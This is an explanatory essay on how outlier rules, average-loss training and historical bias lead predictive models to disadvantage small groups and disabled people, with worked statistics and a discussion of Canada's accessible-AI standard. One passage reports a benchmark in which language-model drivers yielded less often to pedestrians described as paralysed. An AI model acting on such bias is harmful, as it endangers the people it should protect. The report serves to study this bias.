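# Outliers, training data and discrimination: why probabilistic systems reproduce group disadvantage even with carefully collected data

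## What an outlier is and how a model learns from past records

A predictive model estimates something unknown about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient has a disease, from the records of other people whose outcome is already known. Banks, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use such models, and some of these models serve women, ethnic minorities, disabled people or other groups worse than everybody else. Wrong entries, or too few entries from the group in question, are the usual explanation and do account for some cases, but a model can also disadvantage a group when every record is accurate. Some people are so unlike the others in the records that the model has little information relevant to them. Other groups have many records, but these accurately describe how employers, courts or lenders treated them in the past, so an accurate prediction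 carries the old disadvantage forward.

Both problems rest on some elementary statistics, namely what makes a data point an outlier and how a model fits past examples.

### Rules for finding outliers

*Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974) defines an outlier as an observation that "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". The analyst should keep such a value if it is an extreme result of ordinary chance, but should investigate and perhaps discard it if it comes from a faulty procedure or a recording error. Hawkins (1980) included the cause in the definition, describing an outlier as an observation that deviates so much that one suspects it was "generated by a different mechanism".

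Grubbs worked at a US Army laboratory and wrote about things like the strength of wire, where a different mechanism usually means that something went wrong. With people, it often doesn't. Someone who lives on seasonal work has an unusual bank statement because the income is irregular, and the statement is correct. So it is safer to define an outlier without reference to error, as a data point, or the person it describes, that lies far from most others by a stated measure of distance or density. A related term, "out of distribution", describes a case unlike the examples a model was trained on, which makes the model's output for that case less reliable. Such a case need not be an outlier. A woman of average height is not an outlier in the population, but she is out of distribution for a model trained only on data about men.

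The words "by a stated measure" matter, because the measures disagree. The simplest is the z-score,

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the data and $s$ the standard deviation, the typical spread around that mean. A common rule flags any value with a z-score beyond 2 or 3 in either direction. Grubbs used the same quantity for the largest value in a sample and compared it with a table of the sizes that chance alone would rarely exceed if all the data came from one bell-shaped (normal) distribution. One of the worked examples has ten breaking strengths of copper wire, nine between 568 and 584 pounds and one of 596. The mean is 575.2, the standard deviation 8.70, and the z-score of the strongest piece 2.39, which chance would produce less than 5% of the time. A quicker test, which compares the gaps between the sorted values, gives 0.462 against a threshold of 0.477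 and lets the same piece of wire pass.

The doubtful value also affects the mean and standard deviation used to test it. Without the 596, the other nine pieces have a mean of 572.9 and a standard deviation of 5.0, which puts the doubtful value 4.6 standard deviations from the mean instead of 2.39. In a sample of $n$ values, no z-score can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. For ten values that limit is 2.85, so a three-standard-deviation rule would never flag anything.

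John Tukey's fences, from 1977, resist this stretching. They use the quartiles, which, as a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, explains, are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the data, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$. The rule flags any value outside

$$[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)\,].$$

One wild value hardly moves a quartile. The quartiles do still describe whoever happens to fill the middle half of the data.

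Where each person has several recorded features, the Mahalanobis distance generalises the z-score:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of means and $S$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8. A person 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both has a distance of 1.6, which is unremarkable. A person 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of 4.7, although neither value is unusual on its own. If the data included more people with that mixed profile, the correlation would weaken, and at a correlation of zero the same person's distance would be 2.1.

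These formulas work best when the data have a known, fairly regular shape. In data mining the shape is almost always unknown, as Knorr (1997) observed, and fitting one to a large dataset takes a lot of computation. Density methods avoid the difficulty by looking only at a point's surroundings. The best-known, the local outlier factor, finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of a point $p$ and divides their average local density by the density around $p$ itself:

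$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\mathrm{density}(o)}{\mathrm{density}(p)}.$$

A value near 1 means that the area around $p$ is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours, and a value well above 1 marks $p$ as an outlier. The analyst's choice of $k$ affects small groups. With $k = 20$, people in a cluster of 50 similar people can have all their nearest neighbours inside the cluster, so nobody in it stands out. In a cluster of five, each person has only four neighbours inside the cluster and the other 16 are further away, so all five score high.

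### A small group under a two-standard-deviation rule

All four rules therefore depend on who else is in the data. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 people belong to a large group with a mean score of 50, and the other 50 people belong to a small group with a mean score of 65. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 65 is as typical in the small group as a score of 50 is in the large one.

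The mean score of all 1,000 people is 50.75. The overall variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, $25 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \times 15^2 = 35.7$, which makes the standard deviation 5.97. A two-standard-deviation rule therefore accepts scores from 38.8 to 62.7. It flags about 2% of the large group (about 17 people) and about 68% of the small group (about 34 people). The small group makes up 5% of the data but about two thirds of the people flagged, and most of its members are flagged for scores that are typical of their group.

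If the groups are equal in size and nothing else changes, the mean moves to 57.5, the standard deviation grows to 9.0, the accepted range runs from 39.5 to 75.5, and the rule flags about 2% of each group. Tukey's fences behave similarly. They flag about 52% of the small group and 0.4% of the large one in the original data, but almost nobody when the groups are equal in size. The scores within each group are essentially the same in both versions, so the change in who is flagged comes from the groups' relative sizes.

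### Learning by average error

Flagging people as unusual is only one use of data. Most models predict. Each training example pairs a person's recorded features (age, income, past payments) with a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. Training then searches for the settings $\theta$ that make the average penalty for wrong predictions as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

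Here $x_i$ stands for the features of person $i$, $y_i$ for the label, and $\ell$ for the penalty (loss). Under the usual penalties, such as squared error, the best prediction for people with the same features is the proportion of them whose label is "yes". If 30 of every 100 past borrowers with a given set of features defaulted, the model that minimises the average loss predicts 30% for the next borrower with those features. In this sense a model estimates the probability of the label given the features, but the formula does not include the reasons the 30 defaulted.

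Every example carries the same weight, $1/n$. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of automated test scoring, split the average by group to show what follows:

$$\text{average loss} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} \times (\text{average loss in group } g).$$

The gradient, which sets the direction in which each training step adjusts the model, splits the same way. Each group's weight in the gradient therefore equals its share of the data.

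A group that makes up 1% of the data has very little effect on a model's average error. If a dataset has 9,900 records from group A and 100 from group B, and a model gets 10% of A and 50% of B wrong, its average error is 10.4%. For a yes-or-no question, the model does no better on group B than a coin toss. Cutting group B's error to 10% would lower the average to 10.0%, but so would cutting group A's error from 10% to 9.6%, because either change removes about 40 mistakes.

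The low average error also depends on the mix of groups staying the same. In a district where group B makes up 20% of the population, the same model errs 18% of the time. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives the general rule that the change in average error depends on how much the group shares change, how much the groups' errors differ, and whether the shift is towards the group with the higher error.

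A group's small share of the records does the most harm when the groups follow different patterns. As an extreme case, suppose that group B makes up 1% of the records, that short credit histories are equally common in both groups, and that 80% of people with short histories repay in group A but only 20% in group B. A model that doesn't know people's groups gives everyone with a short history a 79.4% chance of repaying ($0.99 \times 80 + 0.01 \times 20$), which is close to the true rate for A but about 59 percentage points too high for B. Recording the group lets the model estimate the two rates separately, but the estimate for B is still much less precise. If 40 people in group B have short histories, the model can estimate their 20% rate to within about 12 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the 3,960 people in group A.

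Wang and colleagues measured the effect on real answers to the California Science Test, which human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and English learners with the top score accounted for less than 1% of all answers. The researchers took five questions with roughly 200,000 answers each and trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on 1% of the training portion to imitate the shortage of data in smaller tests. On every question, the gap between English learners and others in the share receiving the top score was 3.4% to 9.0% larger in the model's scores than in the human scores. The increase is modest in absolute terms, between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, but it arose in training and was not present in the labels. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to associate high scores with the phrasing typical of other high-scoring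 pupils, and so gave lower scores to English learners who knew the science but phrased it differently.

They then tried to narrow the extra gap. Copying the answers of the few high-scoring learners many times over narrowed it on three questions and widened it on two. Their own method used a language model to rewrite good answers from other pupils in the style of English learners, and added 20 of the rewritten answers to the training data. This narrowed the extra gap on four of the five questions, but the improvement was statistically clear on only some of them.

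Another approach changes what training minimises. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group by giving high-loss groups more weight as training goes on. The basic version requires a record of each person's group. *ProME* (2026) is one attempt to train without such records, on the ground that average training accuracy hides failures on rare groups.

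### Four causes of disadvantage

Collecting more data can fix a model that had too few examples, but it may not help a model with a different fault. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two imaginary engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves because it had lacked examples. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates, trained on the ratings of human assessors, and it seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but the model doesn't change. His data already had enough examples, but the labels recorded the assessors' opinions of the candidates, and the new records reflected the same opinions.

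Their framework sorts the sources of harm into six kinds, and a later version, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises, has seven. Several arise after data collection, for instance when developers test a model on the wrong population or officials use it for a purpose it was not built for. Three concern the data themselves: historical bias, representation bias and measurement bias. Measurement bias covers both wrong labels and labels that measure the wrong thing. These need different repairs, so they are counted separately here, which makes four causes that concern the data.

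Historical bias is disadvantage that exists in the world and therefore appears even in accurate, complete records. Suresh and Guttag point out that women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that returns 5% women matches that figure, but people may still reasonably object to it.

A representation gap occurs when the training data has too few examples of a group for a model to learn its patterns. Uneven collection can cause one. For example, about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China. But a sample that accurately reflects the population can have the same gap. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the sample, and the model will probably still be less reliable for that group.

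Label bias means the recorded answers are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. For example, doctors miss or misdiagnose conditions with self-reported pain as a symptom more often in women than in men, so diagnoses are a less accurate record of which women have the condition. Random errors that affect everyone equally do less harm because they cancel out with enough data.

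A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for something else, as a postcode may for ethnicity. A proxy target is a label that is itself a proxy. Arrests, for example, often stand in for crimes. Where police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, the same amount of crime leads to more arrests there, even if every arrest is recorded accurately.

| Cause | Can it survive perfectly accurate records? | Does more data, collected the same way, help? |
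|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Yes | No |
| Representation gap | Yes | Yes, if enough of it comes from the group |
| Label bias | No | No |
| Proxy target | Yes | No |

Accurate records rule out label bias but not the other three. The right-hand column follows from Suresh and Guttag's distinction between sampling people and turning them into features and labels, since collecting more data changes only the sampling.

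Training a model to minimise average error is especially likely to reproduce historical bias, because the biased prediction is the accurate one. Suppose a firm promoted 300 of 1,000 employees in group A within five years and 150 of 1,000 in group B, that managers favoured A, and that the personnel files record the promotions correctly. The predictions that minimise squared error are 30% for A and 15% for B. Predicting 22.5% for everybody would raise the average error, so training moves the model away from that prediction.

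Deleting the column that records the group does not eliminate the gap in predictions. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of the city and the rest live in the south, and promotion depends on group, not address. In the records, 27% of northerners and 18% of southerners were promoted, so a model that has only the address predicts those rates. Its predictions average 25.2% for group A and 19.8% for group B. This one crude proxy preserves more than a third of the original gap, and other columns that differ between the groups would restore more.

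The data cannot show whether such a gap should be called bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence between a relevant variable and a sensitive characteristic that in principle should not exist, so identifying it requires a view about how equal the groups would otherwise be. Someone who thinks group B's lower promotion rate reflects free choices will see a good forecast where someone else sees injustice. The data can also be misleading about the cause, because an unrepresentative sample can create a spurious link between group and outcome that looks just like one left by unequal treatment.

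### Counting errors group by group

The question of how often a model errs, and on whom, is less contentious. To measure this, we start with a confusion matrix, a table that compares predictions with outcomes. Suppose a school authority has a model that flags pupils for free tutoring if they seem likely to fail an exam. Group A has 1,000 pupils and group B has 200.

| | A: would fail | A: would pass | B: would fail | B: would pass |
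|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 64 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 16 | 108 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. Here it is 20% in A (200 of 1,000) and 40% in B (80 of 200).

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged. It is 10% in both groups (80 of 800 and 12 of 120).

The false discovery rate is the share of the model's flags that are wrong. It is 33% in A (80 of 240) and 16% in B (12 of 76).

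Statistical parity requires the model to select or flag each group at the same rate. This model fails the requirement, since it flags 24% of A and 38% of B.

Equal opportunity requires a model to select people for whom the outcome is true at the same rate in each group. This model meets that requirement because, in each group, it finds 80% of the pupils who would fail.

So the same predictions are fair by some measures and unfair by others, which is unavoidable to some degree when base rates differ. Suresh and Guttag add that the right measure depends on the application. Making decisions independent of group may make sense in hiring, where the law forbids using gender or ethnicity, but would be a mistake in medicine, where both can affect what a symptom means.

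Underrepresentation weakens the audit of a model as well as the model itself, because all of these figures are less reliable for small groups. If 80 pupils in group B would fail, the 80% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. With eight such pupils, the margin would be nearly 30 points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures often flag noise as violations in small groups and miss real violations in large ones because the thresholds are fixed. The thesis proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify when there are too few data to decide. An auditor of the Californian test answers would soon face this shortage. Wang and colleagues note that for a question with about 200 answers from English learners, the portion held out for testing would typically contain three or fewer with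 the top score.

Because training minimizes average error, one repair is reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others so that group and label are less correlated. In the promotion files, 450 of 2,000 employees were promoted. If group made no difference, 225 of them would come from each group. Reweighting therefore counts each promoted member of A as 225/300, or 0.75 of a person, and each promoted member of B as 225/150, or 1.5. It also adjusts the weights of employees who were passed over, to 1.11 for A and 0.91 for B. Both groups then have a promotion rate of 22.5%, and distinguishing between them no longer reduces the model's average error. The model also no longer forecasts what this firm's managers would do, which may or may not suit the firm's purpose.

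### Judging a person by the group

Long before machine learning, economists described the underlying pattern of judging a person by the average of a group, and called it statistical discrimination. Canada's national standard on accessible artificial intelligence instead uses the term for harm to people far from the average.

Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the economists' idea to Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973. Neither assumed any hostility on the part of employers, only that they cannot observe skill directly. In Phelps's model an employer has a test score $t$ for each applicant, which equals true skill $q$ plus random noise, and also observes the applicant's group $j$. The best estimate of skill is a weighted average of the score and the group mean $\mu_j$:

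$$E[q \mid t] = w_j\, t + (1 - w_j)\,\mu_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2 + \sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}.$$

The weight $w_j$ depends on the variance of skill within the group, $\sigma_j^2$, relative to the variance of the noise, $\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2$. The noisier the test, the more the estimate depends on the group average.

If the weight is one half and the groups have mean skills of 60 and 50, two applicants who both score 70 receive estimates of 65 and 60. An applicant from the lower group who scores 90 receives an estimate of 70, losing 20 points where the one who scored 70 lost 10. The gap between score and estimate grows with distance from the group mean, so this kind of inference most disadvantages the people furthest above their own group's average.

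Unequal treatment can arise even if the groups are equally skilled. Suppose both groups have a mean of 60, but the test is less informative for the second, perhaps because of a language barrier, so its scores get a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8. A score of 80 leads to an estimate of 76 in the first group and 70 in the second, while a score of 40 leads to estimates of 44 and 50. Strong applicants in the second group lose and weak ones gain, but the group averages are the same, so checking only the averages would not reveal the problem.

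*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses this theory to explain how a model trained on representative data can still have a disparate impact, the American legal term for a practice that falls harder on a protected group, regardless of intent. It argues that COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, has a disparate impact. Whether this kind of profiling is morally wrong is less settled. A chapter in *Fairness and Nondiscrimination in AI Systems* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an ambitious woman whom employers pass over because women her age leave careers more often than men. The chapter argues that such profiling is a universal feature of human thought and not wrong in itself, but that even a statistically sound profile may be objectionable because the procedure is unfair or the result is unjust.

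Phelps took the differences between groups as given. Arrow proposed a way they could arise between groups that start out identical. Workers can acquire a skill at some cost, and the cost is distributed in the same way in both groups. Employers believe that fewer members of group B have the skill, so they offer members of B less for it. Fewer members of B then find the skill worth acquiring, and the belief comes true. A noisy test can have a similar effect. In a model by Lundberg and Startz that Fang and Moro describe, workers invest in proportion to the weight $w_j$, because this is the share of any improvement that the employer will credit to them. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the group with the noisier test invests 37.5% less. Personnel files from such a labour market would show a real difference in skill, and a model trained on them would predict it correctly.

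## The wheelchair user who travels backwards, and Canada's standard on outliers

In 2015, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, tested machine-learning models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. She tried them on an unusual case, a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Treviranus recalled in *We Count*, a talk for a workshop on machine learning and the web, that every model would have driven the vehicle on and run her friend over. The developers told her to come back when the models had been trained on more data about wheelchair users at intersections. When she did, the newer models produced the same result with greater confidence. Treviranus concluded that the extra data had strengthened their prediction that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

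The story is one person's recollection of a test some years earlier. The talk names no developer or model and gives no recordings, confidence scores or number of trials. Moura (2022), in a policy brief for the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), an American advocacy group, retold a very similar story as anecdotal evidence. In that version, a researcher tested a single model with "visual captures" of the friend pushing herself with her feet and legs. If those were still pictures, the failure means much less, because nobody can tell from a photograph which way a wheelchair is rolling. In *A wheelchair user crossed the street*, remarks to the US National Council on Disability, Tyson (2025) mentioned "modeling and anecdotes" of automated vehicles speeding up near wheelchair users, but gave no data. Tyson also works for DREDF and cites Moura's brief, so this may be the same story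 again.

Before treating the test as a measured result, readers should look for published data, especially the models' input and their output before and after retraining. OCAD University warns in its guidance that people often dismiss harms to disabled people as anecdotal because too few others share them, and it recommends databases of individual incidents. These are a good way to discover failures, because one well-documented case can show that a system fails in a particular way, but not how often.

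### How more data can increase confidence in a wrong prediction

Whatever happened in 2015, the mechanism Treviranus describes is plausible, and a formula from the eighteenth century shows it in its simplest form. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen again when it has happened every time so far. It starts by treating every possible rate $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ wheelchair users who all moved forwards, the estimated chance that the next one will do the same is

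$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After 10 such examples, the estimate is 11/12, or about 92%. After 1,000, it is 1001/1002, or 99.9%, and the estimated chance of any other movement has fallen from 1 in 12 to 1 in 1,002. Including one backwards traveller makes little difference. With 999 people moving forwards and one backwards, the estimate for "forwards" is still 99.8%.

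These estimates are sensible when the model's only information about a person is that she uses a wheelchair, but they are bad for Treviranus's friend because the formula leaves out everything the camera shows her doing.

The rule explains the growth in confidence better than it explains the decision to drive on. A car should brake for a 1 in 12 chance that somebody is about to enter its path, and also for a 1 in 1,002 chance, since a car that accepted the smaller risk would still hit somebody about once in every thousand such encounters. If the models really did drive on, something else must also have been wrong. Perhaps they failed to register the friend as a person. Or the software may have acted on the most likely outcome without weighing how bad the unlikely one would be, and more examples of backwards travel would not fix that.

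### What a model that follows motion could do

A model could also predict this case correctly without training data on wheelchairs or people travelling backwards. Suppose the friend faces the kerb she has just left and pushes herself away from it at 0.8 metres per second. A model built on the assumption that people move in the direction they face would predict that she will be 2.4 metres nearer the kerb after three seconds. She will be 2.4 metres further into the road, so the prediction is wrong by 4.8 metres, more than the width of a traffic lane. A model that extends her last few positions in a straight line would put her in roughly the right place.

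Even a model with a strong expectation about wheelchair users can correct itself if it gives weight to motion. If each reading of the user's direction is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, every reading of "backwards" multiplies the odds of backwards travel by nine. A model that has learned from 10 examples starts at 11 to 1 against, and two readings bring the chance of backwards travel to 88%. After 1,000 examples it starts at 1,001 to 1 against and needs four readings to reach 87%. The extra one-sided data therefore delays the correction by two readings, which for most cameras is a fraction of a second. Real errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the delay would be longer in practice, and erratic movement makes any straight-line prediction less reliable.

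Training may not produce such a model. If everybody in the data faces the way they travel, the two cues always match, and a model that relies on facing makes no more errors in training than one that relies on motion. Minimising average error therefore doesn't favour motion, the cue that would have worked for the friend. A few examples in which the cues differ would change that, and they needn't involve wheelchairs. Examples of people walking backwards while they talk to someone might be enough.

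### Recent tests with wheelchair users

To follow a person's motion, a system must detect the person and recognise them again in the next frame. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, tested both on more than 28,000 images of people with and without wheelchairs, walkers and canes. They trained seven detectors and scored them by average precision, which measures, on a scale out of 100, how well a detector finds the members of a category, avoids false alarms and draws the box in the right place. The detector with the best overall score got 72 for people wheeling themselves, 44 for pedestrians without an aid and 9 for cane users. Canes are thin, and the detectors often mistook their users for pedestrians without an aid. This mistake may not matter much for a car that avoids all pedestrians.

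Wheelchair users are therefore not inherently hard to detect once a detector has been trained on examples of them. But the test was easy. The researchers recorded everything on one day in a car park, with a camera on a four-metre pole and graduate students playing the wheelchair users. Students in borrowed wheelchairs probably move in less varied ways than people who have spent years working out their own way of getting about.

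Tracking each person was harder. One of the two test videos had 35 true tracks, which the best combination of detector and tracker broke into 451 fragments. The fragments averaged about ten seconds, which is usually long enough to see which way someone is going, but many may have been much shorter.

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) studied a later stage of the journey, when a vehicle has to prepare for a passenger whose chair may be manual or powered. They trained four models on 4,362 images from other sources and tested them on 194 photographs. The best model classified 92% of the photographs correctly. It recognised 95% of the manual chairs but only 84% of the powered ones, which made up about a quarter of the test. On a measure that weights both kinds of chair equally, heavy blur reduced its score from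 0.89 to 0.60. The study did not cover collisions. The researchers present the classifier as a preliminary filter that should leave doubtful cases to a person or a second camera.

A different problem appears when a language model makes the driving decision. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) presents a benchmark that varies the description of a pedestrian and records whether the model yields. Most of the models stopped almost every time, while Qwen-3 had a median stop rate of about 70%. All of them yielded less often to pedestrians described as "paralysed". The paper attributes such patterns to human biases that the models inherit, so this problem is closer to prejudice in the training text than to a shortage of examples. A camera could not see that a pedestrian is paralysed, which limits what the result implies for an actual car.

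These tests show that "detects wheelchair users" can be true of a system that has never had to deal with an unusual one, though they were not designed to reproduce the 2015 test.

### Disability as a group without common features

The developers' advice to Treviranus assumed that wheelchair users resemble one another enough for data about some to help with the rest. That assumption is even weaker for disabled people as a whole. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, argues that disability differs in this respect from gender, race or age because it has many dimensions, varies in severity, often changes over time and can include several conditions at once. Even a narrow category can be misleading, and Trewin cites a saying from the autism community that if you have met one person with autism, you have met one person with autism. Treviranus makes the point in statistical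 terms, saying that the only thing disabled people's data have in common is their distance from the mean.

People with the same device can also need different things from the same place. *Passable for Whom?* (2026), a study of pavement accessibility, notes that a missing kerb ramp stops one wheelchair user but is a short detour for another. Accessibility maps still give each place a single label, and models trained on the maps learn to reproduce it. Even if that label accurately averages everyone's answers, it can be wrong for both wheelchair users.

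This makes balanced data hard to collect. Two independent conditions that each affect 1% of people occur together in only one person in 10,000, and knowing about each separately may not reveal what the combination is like. Philippa Duell-Piening, a disability human rights scholar, adds in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) that the rarest people in a dataset are also the easiest to identify, even with their names removed. A few linked characteristics may be enough to identify them. So the people whose data a developer most needs would take the largest privacy risk by providing it, and Duell-Piening doubts that the benefit is certain enough to justify asking them.

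Disclosing a disability can also put job applicants at a disadvantage. Trewin cites a field experiment in which applications that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome received 26% fewer positive responses, although neither condition was likely to affect the work. Many applicants therefore don't disclose their disability, and an employer who doesn't know which applicants are disabled can't check how a model treats them.

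Even with full disclosure, a check may reveal very little. Trewin imagines 1,000 applicants for a job, 50 of them disabled, from whom an automated system picks 20 to interview. Statistical parity requires about one disabled person on the shortlist. Suppose that five of the 50 use screen readers or magnifiers, that the online test works badly with these tools, and that the system treats slow answers as a sign of low skill. It could reject all five and still satisfy parity by choosing one of the other 45. Their absence would not look suspicious either, because if the system picked applicants at random, each would have a 2% chance of selection and all five would be rejected about 90% of the time. An auditor would need to see about 30 similar rounds with none of these applicants selected before the probability of that result under random selection fell below 5%.

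### What the Canadian standard requires

Canada's national standard on accessible AI, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025), starts from this difficulty. Accessibility Standards Canada published it in December 2025, and Treviranus chaired the committee that developed it. The standard defines statistical discrimination as the harm that statistical reasoning does to outliers, people whose data lie far from the average. Unlike economists' definition of the term, this one covers a person whom no available group describes well.

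The definition also includes the claims that statistical reasoning is "inaccurate or wrong for people who are not statistically average" and that this kind of discrimination "cannot be addressed by ensuring proportional representation in data".

The second claim follows quite directly from the arithmetic. If one wheelchair user in 1,000 travels backwards, a proportional sample of 1,000 contains one of them, and the rule of succession still gives 99.8% for "forwards". But the claim applies only to proportional representation. A developer who knew about backwards travel could collect 500 examples of it, far more than its share, and a model could learn what it looks like. That works only for differences somebody has thought of. The standard still requires organisations to prevent underrepresentation in training data, so it treats better data as necessary but insufficient.

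The standard's main answer is to let disabled people opt out of AI-assisted decisions. Clause 11.2.6 bars organisations from subjecting them to such decisions without informed consent, understanding and access to equivalent alternatives. An alternative is equivalent only if it matches the automated route in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. Clause 12.11 calls for the option of having a person with expertise in the needs of disabled people make the decision, supervise the system or make the final determination, and for organisations to keep staff who can do this. For example, a blind student could refuse exam software that monitors for suspicious eye movements and ask for a human invigilator, without penalty.

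Clause 12.4.2 also requires those who plan, build, run and govern a system to have the expertise to recognise when avoiding discrimination means that some people "should not be subjected to AI-assisted decisions" because they are outliers in the distributions the system uses. An annex gives the example of face images from 100,000 people, more than 90% of them without disabilities. These data are appropriate for helping flight attendants check passports if a person can step in without delay, but not for controlling the door of a building with no human oversight and no way to bypass the system.

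An organisation can apply the consent rule only to people it knows to be disabled. Clause 11.4.3 partly solves this problem by offering an alternative to all clients, employees and other affected people, so nobody has to disclose a disability to use it. But consent doesn't help at an intersection, because a pedestrian can't opt out of a passing car or ask for an equivalent one with a human driver. Other clauses fit that case better, such as those that require comparable accuracy for disabled people, a public register of harms, and a halt to any system that no longer meets the criteria.

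The standard is voluntary. The word "shall" marks what an organisation must do if it wants to comply, but Accessibility Standards Canada cannot force anyone to comply. A law or regulation could make the standard mandatory.

### Is statistics wrong for everyone who is not average?

The standard also makes a much more ambitious claim, that statistical reasoning is inaccurate or wrong for people who aren't average. Treviranus defends a version of it in University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*. For several decades she has asked people what they need to thrive, and she describes the plotted answers as a "human starburst", with 80% of the points in the central 20% of the space and the rest scattered widely around them. In her view, any statistical finding is accurate for the average person, less accurate for people further from the centre and wrong for those at the edge.

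Taken literally, the claim would apply to nearly everybody. If being average on a characteristic means falling in the middle half of the population, only one person in 1,024 is average on ten independent characteristics. Predictions would have to be wrong for the other 1,023, but they are often right.

Distance from the average does make an estimate less certain, but by how much depends on the amount of data and on whether the pattern continues that far out. When an analyst fits a straight line to $n$ people, the uncertainty (standard error) of the estimated average outcome at a value $x_0$ is

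$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{(n-1)\,s_x^2}},$$

where $s$ is the spread of outcomes around the line, and $\bar{x}$ and $s_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the characteristic. With 1,000 people, the uncertainty is 0.03 of that spread at the average and 0.10 for somebody three standard deviations away. It has tripled and is still small. With 20 people, the figures are 0.22 and 0.72. The formula assumes that the straight line holds at the edge too. Where it doesn't, as with the friend who moves the opposite way from everyone else, the prediction can be badly wrong while the calculated uncertainty remains low.

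Most modern models don't fit straight lines. Some of the best evidence about how they treat rare cases comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, a 2020 paper by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. The paper considers populations made up of many types, most of them rare, which statisticians call long-tailed distributions. A learner that sees only one example of a type can't tell whether that example represents a rare type or is a mistake. Feldman proved that the learner must still fit such examples to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases.

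Fitting them amounts to memorisation in a precise sense. For a training example $i$ with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is the difference that including the example makes to the chance of getting that same example right:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{model trained with } i \text{ predicts } y_i] - \Pr[\text{model trained without } i \text{ predicts } y_i].$$

A picture's memorisation score measures how much more often models classify it correctly when it is in their training data. If 90% of models trained with the picture classify it correctly and 20% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.7. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang estimated these scores by training thousands of image classifiers on random parts of standard datasets. Highly memorised pictures tended to be unusual or wrongly labelled. Removing them from the training data reduced accuracy on new pictures more than removing the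 same number at random, partly because some unusual test pictures had only one close match in the training data.

A flexible model trained on one example of a wheelchair user who travels backwards may recognise the next. The rule of succession could never do this because it treats all wheelchair users alike. The benefit disappears if someone deletes that single example as noise during data cleaning. Methods that limit memorisation, for instance to protect privacy or shrink a model, also tend to disadvantage rare types the most.

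Memorisation can't help people whose type is absent from the data. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how common they are. The chance that the next person belongs to a new type is about equal to the share of people in the data who are the only example of their type. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 people includes 2,000 who are the only examples of their type and 700 types with exactly two examples. About 20% of future cases will then belong to types the model has never seen, and another 14% ($2 \times 700 / 10{,}000$) to types it has seen once. A model that memorises well can serve many of the 14%, but it can serve the 20% reliably only if their types resemble ones in the data.

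The standard's statement is therefore too broad as a description of statistics, though it fits the people in that last group fairly well. It would be more defensible to say that predictions become unreliable for people when a model has few or no similar examples and the patterns it learned from others don't apply to them. Neither minority membership nor distance from the average is enough to identify these people.

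### Sending unusual cases to a person

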